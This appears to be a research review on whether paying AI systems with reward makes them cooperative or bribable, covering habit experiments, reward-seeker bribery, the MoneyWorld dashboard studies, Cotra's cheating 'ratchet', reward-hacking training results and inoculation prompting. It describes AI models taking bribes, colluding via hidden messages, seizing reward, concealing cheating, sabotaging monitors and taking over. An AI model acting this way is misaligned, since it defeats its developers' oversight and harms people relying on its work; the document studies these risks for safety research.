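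Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts, two of them using versions of Tricomi's own experiment. In another, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, with either two or 33 practice trials for each signal. After the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, the students with more practice were no more likely than the others to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. Two later attempts to replicate Tricomi's experiment, one run in several laboratories, also found no effect of longer training.

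Most participants in those two replications kept working for the snack they had supposedly had enough of, however long they had trained. The researchers suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack because they would receive what they had earned at the end of the experiment and could eat it later.

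To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that stood for real money, then announced that one of the two would cost participants money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly cut back on pressing for that picture. They included 40 of the 52 trained for three days and 31 of the 55 trained for one day, the reverse of what a theory of habits predicts. The students who cut back least also tended to rate the devalued prize as more pleasant, and the researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed the two snack replications.

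Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite a study in which smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes because they knew they would want more later. An AI that cared about its future rewards might likewise keep seeking reward after a generous payment. An observer could mistake this for a habit that payment cannot affect, when in fact the payment had not satisfied the AI.

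One experiment did find an effect of longer training. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) gave people a phone game in which they could look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. After a few days or more than a week of play, players saw a message that their warehouse was full. Any more gold that day would be worthless, and each visit still had a small cost. The researchers estimated, using a statistical model, that visits fell by about 88% in the group with short training and by 77% and 72% in two groups with long training, so even the long-trained players mostly stopped. A separate score for each player's sensitivity to the change did not differ between short and long training.

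Habits are easier to detect when people have little time to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people learned two sets of responses and had to switch between them. Those with more practice favoured the set they had practised most when they answered within about a second, but this bias had largely disappeared when they took about three seconds. People may therefore form habits in these experiments but override them when they have time. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* used a different method, checking whether people stop responding when rewards no longer depend on their actions, and found no evidence of habits.

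A language model that answers immediately might similarly show trained habits that it would override if it reasoned first. But reasoning could lead it back to reward-seeking as easily as to helpfulness, as in the o3 transcript that ended in a broken promise.

### How much applies to trained networks

In rats, habits and goal-directed behaviour depend on partly separate brain circuits. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a computer model that reproduces Adams's result, but its designers built in both a fast process that relies on stored values and a slow one that works out consequences. A language model has no such division built in. Training might produce something similar, but we could not reliably tell from the number of rewards whether it had. The two lever-pulling networks in section two learned by the same rule, but only one formed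 a fixed habit.

Reward also reaches animals and language models differently. A rat eats its pellet and can learn that it tastes worse on a full stomach. In ordinary training, a language model usually doesn't see its score, so any estimate of what another point of reward would be worth has to come from text, its instructions or indirect effects of training. Hunger also rises and falls without any learning, and nothing similar is known to happen to a model's reward-seeking.

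The research on pay is even harder to apply. If rewards reduce people's interest by making them feel controlled, nothing in the training formula corresponds to that feeling. A language model could still imitate the loss of interest, because it learned from a lot of writing by and about people who work for pay. Mallen similarly suggests that a satisfied AI might slack off partly because it had picked up human laziness from its training text. If models imitate people in these ways, the wording of an offer might matter as well as its size, and a payment worded like a bribe might do more damage than one worded like thanks.

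A developer could run Adams's experiment on language models by training copies of one model to cooperate for payment, some briefly and some for much longer. The developer would then truthfully tell the copies that their scores no longer depended on what they did, and compare how often they cooperated without further training. A second set of copies, trained to cheat on tests, would show whether cheating persisted too. A copy that kept cooperating or cheating might be acting from habit or might not have believed the announcement, and a cooperative copy might simply want to help. The developer would therefore need to check what each copy believed about its score, just as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking whether each person still wants the prize.

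## Does a paid reward-seeker serve whoever controls the reward?

A system can want reward without caring who provides it. If it cooperates because it wants its developer's payments, it might cooperate just as readily with a thief who had copied its weights, or with another AI that promised to pay more. It might also try to give itself the reward.

### The reward button

In the simplest case, from *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines an AI that wants only for someone to press a button on the wall. He thinks its owner could get a great deal of work out of it. The owner might give the AI an account holding $100,000 and promise to press the button after withdrawing $1 billion from it, with a year's delay so that lawyers and accountants can look for crimes. The owner wouldn't need to understand how the AI made the money. The AI would need to trust the promise, so Byrnes recommends building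 a record of keeping such promises.

This arrangement doesn't make the AI loyal to its owner. A burglar who took over the room could make the same offer and get the same work after pressing the button as promised a few times. Byrnes is more worried about the AI taking the button for itself. Once it could seize the button, or manipulate people into pressing it, it would no longer need the bargain, and it might get rid of anyone able to interfere. Having two copies of the AI argue against each other, with the owner pressing the button for the more convincing one, might not prevent this, because both copies would gain from controlling the buttons and so would have a reason to work together against the owner.

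In the passage from *Superintelligence* that Byrnes quotes, Bostrom points out that an AI might also doubt that its owner will deliver the reward. The owner might change their mind, demand more for the same reward, or fail to notice that the AI had done its part. If the AI thought these risks together were larger than the risk of a failed seizure, it would have a reason to seize the reward even if its wants were modest.

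*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a small experiment in which reinforcement learning agents had a bounded reward signal that, like hunger, could be satisfied. Agents that could satisfy the signal themselves did worse at their task than agents without the signal. Adding a modest penalty for doing so restored their performance. So even a reward signal that is easy to satisfy can harm a system's work if the system can satisfy it without penalty.

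A language model's reward is a number inside a training process. An outsider with access to that process could influence the model by changing the number. Without access, they could still change what the model reads about the number by editing a prompt, a shared file or a scoreboard.

### Models that learned to follow a dashboard

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained language models on MoneyWorld, a set of invented workplace decisions in which a model could see the measure its training rewarded. They found that a model could become "addicted" to the displayed payoff. It pursued the payoff in new kinds of work, neglected its real task to do so, and followed the payoff wherever the researchers moved it. The design and figures below are second-hand, from *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), a podcast episode about the paper with an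 AI-written script.

In each decision, the model gets a role, a task and a menu of actions in plain English. Every action earns some money, which serves as the reward in training. Each action also has a score for how well it does the real job, which the researchers used only for measurement. The actions that earn the most do the job badly.

In the first version, the wording of the menu reveals which action earns the most. The researchers trained three copies of the model, one with a dashboard showing its earnings, one with the dashboard hidden, and one with a dashboard of random figures. All three learned to choose the action that earned the most, and the quality of their work fell from about 8.5 to 3. Seeing the dashboard made no difference, and editing the displayed balance didn't change what the model did. These results held for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The theory predicts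 this, because reading the dashboard earns the model nothing extra when the menu already reveals the best-paid action, so reward cannot strengthen a habit of reading it.

In the second version, the model has to read the dashboard to find out what pays. The money might go to the fastest action one time and to the action that most pleases the user another time. An action that matches the dashboard earns about 14, an honest action that fixes the real problem earns about 4, and a blind guess among the other actions earns less than 3 on average. The copy that trained with a visible dashboard followed it in 97% to 100% of decisions it had not seen before. When the researchers rewrote the dashboard, the copy changed its choice to match. When they hid it, the copy chose the best-paid kind of action only about 10% of the time and was otherwise honest. Copies that trained with a hidden or random dashboard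 stayed honest throughout.

Che and Wu then tested whether this habit could override safe behaviour. They trained a model only on ordinary money tasks, such as tutoring, sales and customer support. They tested it on subjects such as hiring, legal intake and healthcare triage, where the original model always chose the safe action. The trained model took an unsafe kind of action every time the dashboard showed that it paid, and chose the safe action every time the dashboard was hidden. In one healthcare example, the trained model marked a case as low priority to clear the queue, whereas the original model sent it for review.

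The test closest to a bribe kept the normal payment for the safe action and offered about three times as much for an unsafe one. The model with money training took the bribe in all three runs where it was displayed and in none of the three where it was hidden. A model without money training took the displayed bribe in one run of three, or perhaps two of three in a longer test. The models could learn during these runs, and each run ended at one extreme or the other, depending on whether the model ever tried the higher-paying action.

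These results call for caution, partly because three runs are very few. The most striking percentages also come from a training method that scores every available action, including those the model didn't choose. Under ordinary training, where a model learns only from its own choices, the trained habit carried over to about 77% to 83% of new decisions that didn't involve safety, although the switch between safe and unsafe behaviour was still complete. One model with 4 billion weights showed no effect until the researchers changed a training setting. Every decision was a single multiple-choice question, whereas a working agent takes many steps and isn't limited to a short list of actions.

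Whoever wrote the dashboard effectively chose what these models did. But the models had no sign that anyone except their usual operator had written it, so they were not knowingly serving a rival. They may also have learned only to match whatever the dashboard named, without comparing amounts. The safe action in the bribe test paid about a third as much as the unsafe one, far less than the nearly full payment Mallen proposes. A useful follow-up would raise the safe payment to 99% of the bribe. A model that compared amounts might then stay safe, but one that only matched the dashboard would still take the unsafe action.

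The difference between the two versions of MoneyWorld suggests that a developer should always tie payment to cooperation. A system that knows what cooperation involves then doesn't need to read the offer, so training is unlikely to make it depend on offers. If the developer keeps changing what it pays for, the system must read each offer before it can act, which is the condition that produced the dependence in MoneyWorld.

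Hiding the dashboard suppressed the unsafe choices but didn't remove the habit, and the choices returned as soon as the researchers showed the dashboard again. A developer who pays a system with reward can't easily use this remedy, because the system has to know about the payment.

### Offers from rivals, other AIs and the future

In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from Redwood Research, Mallen argues that a reward-seeker is easy to satisfy, which helps adversaries as well as developers. Either can get the AI to cooperate by offering it a reward score, and an adversary doesn't have to offer it money or a share of power.

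An offer of reward only works if the AI believes it. A stranger who writes "help me and I will give you a high score" has no access to the training process, so a sensible reward-seeker would ignore them. A government or company that had stolen the weights could deliver the reward immediately, because it would be running the training itself.

Mallen thinks other AIs could also make credible promises of reward. Most copies of a reward-seeking AI want reward only for themselves, and one copy would readily report another to get it. But a single copy with larger ambitions could promise the others reward for helping it take over, using messages hidden in ordinary text or a shared memory that people can't read. If the AIs looked capable of succeeding, the others would probably believe the promise, since rewarding them afterwards would take almost none of the winner's resources.

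This could undermine one of the main advantages Redwood Research sees in reward-seekers. Developers can have one copy of a model check another's work. A copy that wants only its own reward has no obvious reason to hide what it finds, whereas two copies that share a long-term aim might cover for each other. But a reward-seeking checker might also keep quiet if it expected the other copy to end up in charge and reward its silence.

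In the most speculative version, the AI is influenced without anyone sending it a message. Mallen suggests that whoever ends up in power will probably reward AIs that helped them earlier, because doing so takes so few resources. They could look up the record of an old action and give it a high reward, or run many simulations of the AI's situation and reward the copies that acted as they wished. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations would then have a reason to act that way. This reasoning would make the AI more loyal to its developers if it expected them to win, but it might start helping their enemies now if it expected the enemies to win.

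Mallen calls this plausible but quite uncertain. The AI would have to care about a reward that might arrive years later, and guess who will hold power and what they will want. Different future powers might also reward opposite actions, which would weaken the incentive. He expects the problem to be most noticeable when AIs do or monitor very high-stakes work, because many people would want to influence those AIs' decisions.

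### Reward for one task or for many

How easily someone else could get an AI to serve them by offering it reward depends on which rewards it seeks. An on-episode reward-seeker seeks only the reward for its current episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also seeks reward on other episodes, perhaps on all the work of copies that share its weights.

Anyone who controls a reward can win over an on-episode reward-seeker with a small amount of it, but only for one task at a time, because the AI cares only about reward on its current task. It gains nothing by protecting other copies, or by hiding its motives so that developers keep it in use. A single task can still do great harm, for example if the AI approves flawed security software. The developer has an advantage over a briber because it can give such an AI nearly everything it wants on the spot.

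A beyond-episode reward-seeker is much harder to pay. Suppose it wants high reward on everything its copies do over the next ten years. The developer can pay for today's task but can only promise the rest, so the AI has to consider whether the developer will still be in business, control the model and be willing to pay. A rival who seemed likely to hold lasting power could make a more convincing promise. In practice, such an AI would also behave much like a schemer, because it has reasons to help its other copies, conceal its motives in tests and protect whatever process will reward it in future.

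An AI might care only about the reward for its current episode, yet not mind when that reward arrives. It would have no interest in its other copies, but a promise to reward today's action twenty years from now could still sway it.

It is unclear whether training tends to produce on-episode reward-seekers, which want reward only for their own episode, or beyond-episode ones, which also want it for their other copies. People usually write about an AI system as one thing with one name, so a model may start out identifying with all its copies. Training discourages a copy from wanting reward for the others when helping them lowers its own reward, for example if it can earn reward by honestly reporting another copy's cheating. But a capable AI could learn to sacrifice its other copies during training and still want reward for them later. The two motives differ mainly in what the AI counts as itself,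 so notes passed between copies might turn an on-episode reward-seeker into a beyond-episode one after testing had finished.

Developers have some influence over whether a reward-seeker undermines them through the size of the tasks they assign. Redwood Research notes that a reward-seeker with a huge assignment, such as advancing the state of the art in AI, might gain from serious attempts to undermine its developers. An agent with a small budget to improve one part of training has less opportunity. But when work is divided this way, agents that care only about their own pieces collaborate less well.

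### Whether a satisfied AI is harder to bribe

Mallen's main answer to manipulation is to pay the AI. An AI that already has nearly all the reward it wants, and expects to keep getting it, has little to gain from a bribe. But if the payments strengthened its desire for reward, the same bribe would be more tempting.

Suppose an AI gives reward a weight of w and gives everything else it cares about, such as keeping its word, a weight of 1 − w. Count the most reward it could want as 1. The developer pays a share s of that, and the AI believes with probability q that the developer will really pay, so loyalty is worth qs in reward. A briber offers the full amount, which the AI expects to receive with probability p, but accepting means losing the developer's payment. Betrayal also costs the AI's other motives an amount c. By accepting, the AI gains w(p − qs) and loses (1 − w)c, so it betrays its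 developer if

(w / (1 − w)) × (p − qs) > c

The left side measures the temptation. The table shows it for p = 0.97 and q = 0.95, where the AI trusts the briber slightly more than the developer.

| Weight on reward (w) | Share the developer pays (s) | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

If c is 0.1, the AI takes the bribe only in the first and last rows. Raising the payment from 50% to 99% reduces the temptation by a factor of about 17. To cancel that reduction, w would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.88. Even if w rose to 0.5, which would be a large change in the AI's character, the temptation would be about a seventh of what it was at the 50% payment.

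Payment protects the developer unless it also makes the AI care about reward far more than about anything else. It is hard to say how likely that is, because nobody has measured how much a real model cares about reward relative to other things. Payments used in training could make a model care more about reward, since reward-seeking grew during OpenAI's training of o3, but steady payments would probably have a weaker effect.

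A greater weight on reward can make the AI more loyal. Suppose the AI thinks the briber has only a 90% chance of paying. With s at 0.99, p − qs is 0.90 − 0.94, which is negative, so the AI refuses the bribe however large w is. The more it cares about reward, the more it would lose by switching to the briber. A stronger wish for reward is dangerous only when the briber's promise is worth more to the AI than the developer's. Few strangers could make such a promise, but an AI that seemed about to take over might be able to.

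Trust matters about as much as the size of the payment. If q fell from 0.95 to 0.5, an AI with w = 0.3 would have a temptation of 0.20 even if the developer had promised it 99%, almost the same as when a trusted developer offered only half. If q rose to 0.98, the bribe would no longer be worth taking. A beyond-episode reward-seeker may well have a low q, because most of what it wants depends on promises about the distant future.

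The formula also assumes that the AI loses its payment when it accepts the bribe. If it expected nobody to notice, it could take the bribe and keep the payment, and its gain in reward would be p(1 − qs). With s at 0.99, this roughly doubles the temptation, to 0.025 when w is 0.3 and 0.52 when w is 0.9. Payment therefore protects better against bribery when developers are good at detecting betrayal.

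A more basic assumption is that the AI can have enough reward. If the AI values ten points ten times as much as one, a briber can offer ten, and the developer's 0.99 becomes about a tenth of what is available. Hedonic adaptation would cause a similar problem, because a fixed payment would satisfy a smaller share of what the AI wants. A model that had learned to match a display without comparing amounts, as the MoneyWorld models may have, would not behave as the formula predicts.

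### Controlling who can make an offer

Mallen suggests several further defences against manipulation. One is to make an AI more confident that its developers will stay in control, which would raise q and lower p. Teaching it something false to achieve this would probably impair its judgement about related matters, so Mallen would mainly consider doing so for copies that monitor others.

Another defence is to train AIs to respond only to incentives that their developers set. In one version, developers train several copies in identical-looking situations, with different people designing the reward for each copy, and then deploy only the copy trained on the developers' reward. This requires the AI to believe that the developers do this. An AI unsure whose wishes to follow would then know that the deployed copy is the one trained to follow the developers.

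Developers could also monitor an AI's written reasoning, or its internal activity, for signs that it is thinking about rewards from outsiders. They could block any action that follows from such thoughts, or train the AI not to have them. But that training might only teach the AI to stop writing them down, as may have happened with the released o3.

Forged offers are the easiest to prevent. If an AI accepts statements about reward only from a part of its prompt that only the developer can edit, an outsider can't pose as the developer by editing a dashboard or leaving a note in a shared file. This doesn't address honest offers from other people, because a system that seeks reward for its own sake may pursue it even when it knows who is offering it.

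## Is it harmless to reinforce cooperation whatever its motive?

A developer who keeps outsiders from making offers still has to decide whether its own payments are safe to train on. According to the benign view introduced in section one, they are safe because rewarding a cooperative system makes cooperation more likely, and it doesn't matter much why the system cooperated.

### The case for ignoring the motive

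Rewarded cooperation may become a habit, as lever-pressing did in some of the rats in section five. The original motive would then matter less with each reward.

A modest desire for reward is also fairly easy to manage. A system that wants a high score on its current task has no use for money or political power, and doing the task properly is usually the easiest way to get the score. If the danger comes mainly from what the system has to do to get reward, as in Mallen's comparison with hunger, developers can remove the danger without changing the desire.

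In the proposal for Redwood Research, Mallen also considers systems that slack off once they have received their reward. A system that cared only about reward would keep working for whatever small bonus remained. If a system slacks off instead, its desire for reward doesn't control its behaviour very tightly, and Mallen asks why such a system would go as far as seizing power to get reward. The drop in effort would then be mild evidence that the system is safe, but weaker evidence about failures that need no plan, such as motives that drift during a long deployment.

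### How punishment can select for concealment

A developer who won't reward a reward-seeking system for cooperating still has to deal with its attempts to get reward by other means. In Cotra's 2022 scenario, mentioned in section one, the developers penalise the AI, Alex, whenever they catch it cheating, such as by disabling a monitoring system to hide flaws in its work. In Mallen's retelling, each round of training produces a more careful or more patient version of the same strategy, until the developers see no misbehaviour. Eventually Alex is confident enough to take control permanently.

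Mallen calls this a ratchet. He thinks the developers' ambition drives it, because they want Alex's work and so train against whatever they discover each time and carry on, when they could have paused.

The formula from section two shows how the ratchet could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work earns 0.8 on average, undetected cheating earns 1 and detected cheating earns −1. Suppose also that reviewers catch 30% of careless cheating but only 2% of careful cheating.

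| Way of working | Share of tasks at first | Average reward | Push from training at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 70% | 0.80 | +0.064 |
| Careless cheating | 25% | 0.40 | −0.077 |
| Careful cheating | 5% | 0.96 | +0.013 |

At first, punishment increases honest work more than careful cheating, because honest work is much more common. Once careless cheating has disappeared, honest work earns less than the average reward, so every further round of training moves the system from honest work toward careful cheating. Reviewers would have to catch more than 10% of careful cheating for honest work to earn more. A developer who stopped training after the first improvement would do much better than one who kept going.

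Payment changes these figures. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for every task on which nobody detects cheating, honest work earns 1 and careful cheating still earns 0.96, so training favours honesty.

Cotra considered several other remedies in the scenario's *Appendices* (Cold Takes blog, 2022) and expected most of them to change Alex's strategy but not its motive. If developers had well-informed people grade how honestly Alex treats less-informed people, Alex would learn to behave as if the best-informed graders available were always watching. It could still exploit whatever those graders got wrong. Cotra compares this to the medieval Catholic Church choosing its most brilliant scholars as graders. Asking Alex to justify its actions would work in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but in economics or policy it would reward arguments that people find persuasive.

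Cotra was less dismissive of staged temptations, in which developers give Alex a chance to hack its own scores and penalise it for trying. Alex would probably avoid some real opportunities because it couldn't tell them from traps. But if it ever did hack its scores, the false reward would immediately strengthen whatever had led it to try, and a later penalty might not fully undo the change.

In 2022 Cotra thought experiments could reveal little about this, because models at the time didn't understand their own situation well enough to tailor their behavior to their graders. OpenAI's measurements suggest that o3 does, but they don't show the rest of the scenario happening.

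The ratchet is a good argument against repeatedly punishing a system for wanting reward, but it doesn't support the claim that motives are irrelevant. If only rewarded behaviour mattered, training against misbehaviour would work. It fails in Cotra's scenario because Alex behaves well out of a wish for reward, which gives it a reason to behave differently whenever nobody is likely to notice. Anyone who cites this scenario to defend paying AI systems with reward has accepted that two systems with the same record can be very different.

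### Honest solutions that increased cheating

Researchers can test whether motives matter by keeping the rewarded behaviour the same and changing only the circumstances around it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it programming problems whose prompts included the tests. One of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that input as a special case. They also told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, adding, "Otherwise, you won't be rewarded". The model cheated in 28% of its answers.

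The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples, according to one researcher's comments on the post. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the instruction still in the prompt. They trained another copy with the instruction removed, so that each answer appeared to be a reply to an ordinary request. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy cheated less than the original model, while the second cheated more, even though every program in its training data was honest.

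The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. It mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered building in a workaround for the wrong results before deciding to write the correct program first. Such thoughts were a natural response to the instruction in the prompt. Training with that instruction removed taught the model to have them unprompted, and it sometimes acted on them when solving new problems.

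Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a similar model even when the trait isn't visible in the text. To check this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

But compared with before training, cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. A reader suggested that if a model already considers cheating, teaching it to do so makes little difference, and the honest endings have the larger effect. If the same is true of payment, training on paid cooperation might do the most harm to systems that rarely think about reward, and might even improve those that think about it constantly.

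Turner, who made the 2022 argument described in section two, counted the result as a success for the idea that reward strengthens the thinking behind an action as well as the action. One commenter thought it supported a narrower claim. The training text contained the suspicious reasoning, so naturally the model learned to write more of it. Whether training also strengthens reasons that a model never writes down is harder to establish, because training strengthens whatever makes the text easiest to produce, which may differ from what originally produced it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help separate these claims, and one of the researchers agreed it would be worth doing.

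The experiment covers one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But it does show that rewarding only good results can still teach bad behaviour.

It also adds to the warning in section four about training on records of paid work. If the developer removes the promise of reward from the prompts before training, the model may learn to think about reward when none is offered. Keeping the promise in would avoid that particular mistake.

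Azarbal, Turner and others later reversed the procedure in *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification*. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Azarbal's team collected answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model as if it had given those answers under prompts that allowed misbehaviour. The model learned to resist misbehaviour even when its instructions permitted it. A developer could try something similar by collecting cooperative answers under prompts that explain why the work matters, then training on them with an offer of reward in the prompt. The model might then learn to think about the work even when offered a reward, though nobody appears to have tested this.

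### Same cheating, different instructions

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studies the opposite case, in which training rewards plainly bad behaviour. Emergent misalignment means that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. In earlier research, for example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

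*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) outlines the Anthropic experiment. Anthropic's researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through invented documents like those in the o3 study. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program early with a signal that everything had succeeded. Models that learned to cheat then behaved badly on unrelated tests, such as whether they would sabotage a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

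Dubiński and colleagues report that ordinary safety training afterwards reduced misbehaviour in conversations to zero. But up to 70% of the original effect remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, so the conversation results alone were misleading.

Changing the instructions worked better. Adding a statement to the training prompt that cheating was acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still earned reward by cheating. Anthropic thinks the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with being a bad character generally, and that permission breaks the association. Anthropic has begun using this method, called inoculation prompting, to train its Claude models.

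Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the method in simpler settings. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the instruction only to the Spanish half produced a model that answered in French.

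They also trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking and on odd artistic tastes, each of which normally causes some emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Instructions that didn't describe the unwanted trait had no such effect, even when their wording was similar.

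Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the model more likely to produce the training answers even before it is trained on them. If a prompt already makes a model likely to write in Spanish, training it to do so requires little change to its weights, and therefore does less to change its behaviour elsewhere.

In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the useful part of the training survives. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. They tried four instructions that asked for or excused such programs. With two of them, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though none of its training examples was a real solution. It had apparently learned to follow requests and lay out code without learning to cheat by default. The method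 also reduced flattery about mistaken mathematics, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and abusive replies to online posts.

Small changes in wording mattered. Telling a model to "behave" as if a user's solution were correct reduced its later tendency to agree with mistakes, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of them produced any cheating before training, so the researchers couldn't use that measure to choose among the instructions.

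### What an offer of payment might teach

These results suggest that an offer of payment may itself act as an inoculation prompt and suppress cooperation, a problem for the benign view that its critics seldom mention. If every training prompt promises reward for cooperating, the promise makes cooperation expected, just as "You always speak in Spanish" makes Spanish expected. Training then does less to make the system cooperative in general. In the additive example in section two, the offer also weakened the push toward helpfulness.

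The same offer might also keep reward-seeking contained. A system needs little change to think about reward when its prompt mentions it, and may not start thinking about reward in response to other prompts. Training with such offers would then produce a system that cooperates for reward when offered it and otherwise behaves much as before. That is less harmful than a general rise in reward-seeking, but the training would not build the dependable habit of cooperation that the benign view predicts.

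This comparison has limits. The inoculation experiments mostly taught models new behaviors, whereas today's models already cooperate on most tasks. So an offer of payment could stop training from making them more cooperative without removing the cooperation they already had. Both inoculation papers also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy fixed answers, while payment would normally involve reinforcement learning.

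### What tests without the trigger can miss

Work published in 2026 found that inoculation often leaves the unwanted trait in place and that certain prompts can trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models then behaved badly both when given that instruction again and when given harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The harmless instructions didn't affect the original model or one trained on secure code.

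Another experiment trained models on answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. This training normally leads a model to identify as Hitler in 31% of its answers to a question about its name, when the question has a particular format. When training included an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters, this became rare in nine of ten runs. But when the test also included that prompt, those nine models gave Hitler's name almost every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some models. A different inoculation prompt prevented nearly all of this leakage, so the experiment shows that the persona can return but doesn't estimate how often it will.

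If payment worked the same way, anything resembling an offer could trigger reward-seeking in a system trained on offers, perhaps even a statement that a task carried no reward. Tests that never mentioned reward would not reveal the problem.

Reinforcement learning may be less prone to this because the model learns from its own text, whereas training that copies fixed answers often uses text that another model wrote. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this difference by training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own text or another model's. When the exact training instruction was present, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if trained on its own text, compared with 21.6% if trained on another model's. Under similar or opposite instructions, the model trained on its own text showed no misalignment. Including written reasoning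 in the training data also reduced misalignment. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with reasoning included and 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it.

Early experiments by Wichers and colleagues also suggested that inoculation may protect less well as training gets longer. Two of the six models they examined became more willing to follow instructions to misbehave.

It is also unclear how generally cheating leads to wider misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment with four open-weight models. All four learned to use cheats that the prompt described, even though it told them not to, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One version of Olmo 7B, which had learned about the cheats from invented documents, framed a colleague in 65% of tests, while GPT-OSS-120B's wider misbehaviour hardly changed in the main prompted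 experiment. In two of the models, the invented documents raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so reward was not always the cause.

Their attempt to reproduce the benefit of inoculation also gave unclear results. They trained Olmo 7B with six different instructions about cheating, and it learned to cheat under all of them, soonest when the instruction encouraged it. Models trained with inoculation prompts did worst on the monitoring and colleague tests, the opposite of what Anthropic found. But in a discussion of the results, one of the researchers agreed that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. Other developers therefore may not get as large a benefit from inoculation as Anthropic did.

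### Motives on work that nobody checks

Training can distinguish between motives only on tasks where they lead to different rewards. Cold Takes mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to collect a gem in a maze, and the gem was always yellow. Seeking gems and seeking yellow things earned the same reward, so the agent's performance in training could not have shown which it was doing. When it later had to choose between a gem of another colour and a yellow object that wasn't a gem, it went for the yellow object.

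For a paid AI, work that nobody can check well may be the equivalent of the differently coloured gem. Suppose that helpfulness and reward-seeking both lead to good work on 95% of tasks that a competent person reviews. On unreviewed tasks, helpfulness still leads to good work 95% of the time, but reward-seeking only 50%, because work that merely looks good is easier to produce. If reward-seeking guides 30% of the system's work, 81.5% of its unreviewed work is good. If payments raise reward-seeking's share to 50%, only 72.5% is good. Reviewed work stays at 95% in both cases, so the developer sees no change.

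These numbers are invented, but the late o3 checkpoint's broken promises show how much a model's conduct can depend on what it thinks its grader values. The difference matters for the hard-to-check safety research that Mallen hopes payment will improve. He worries that a drive to score well already makes such research too sloppy to reduce risk. Training on payments could make the research worse if it strengthened that drive.

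Varying the rewarded tasks can reveal some hidden motives, as varying the colours of the gems would have done for the agent in the maze. Cotra doubts that this would be enough with a capable AI, because it could still work out what sort of person was grading it and would learn that flattery works on nearly everyone. It is also hard to test how an AI behaves when nobody reviews its work, because somebody has to review that work to judge the test.

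Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning matches what the model does. Golechha and colleagues found that some of their models worked through a problem honestly in writing and then submitted a cheat. A developer who read that reasoning would have thought the models were trying to solve the problem. The mismatch was more common when training penalised the model more strongly for drifting from its earlier behaviour, although they compared only a few runs.

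### Which version of the benign view holds up

Motives did matter for the models in these experiments. The same honest programs made cheating more or less common depending on one instruction in the prompt, and in Anthropic's training, a similar change greatly altered what the model learned from being rewarded for cheating. But neither experiment involved payment for cooperation, so they show that this kind of harm is possible but not how large it would be.

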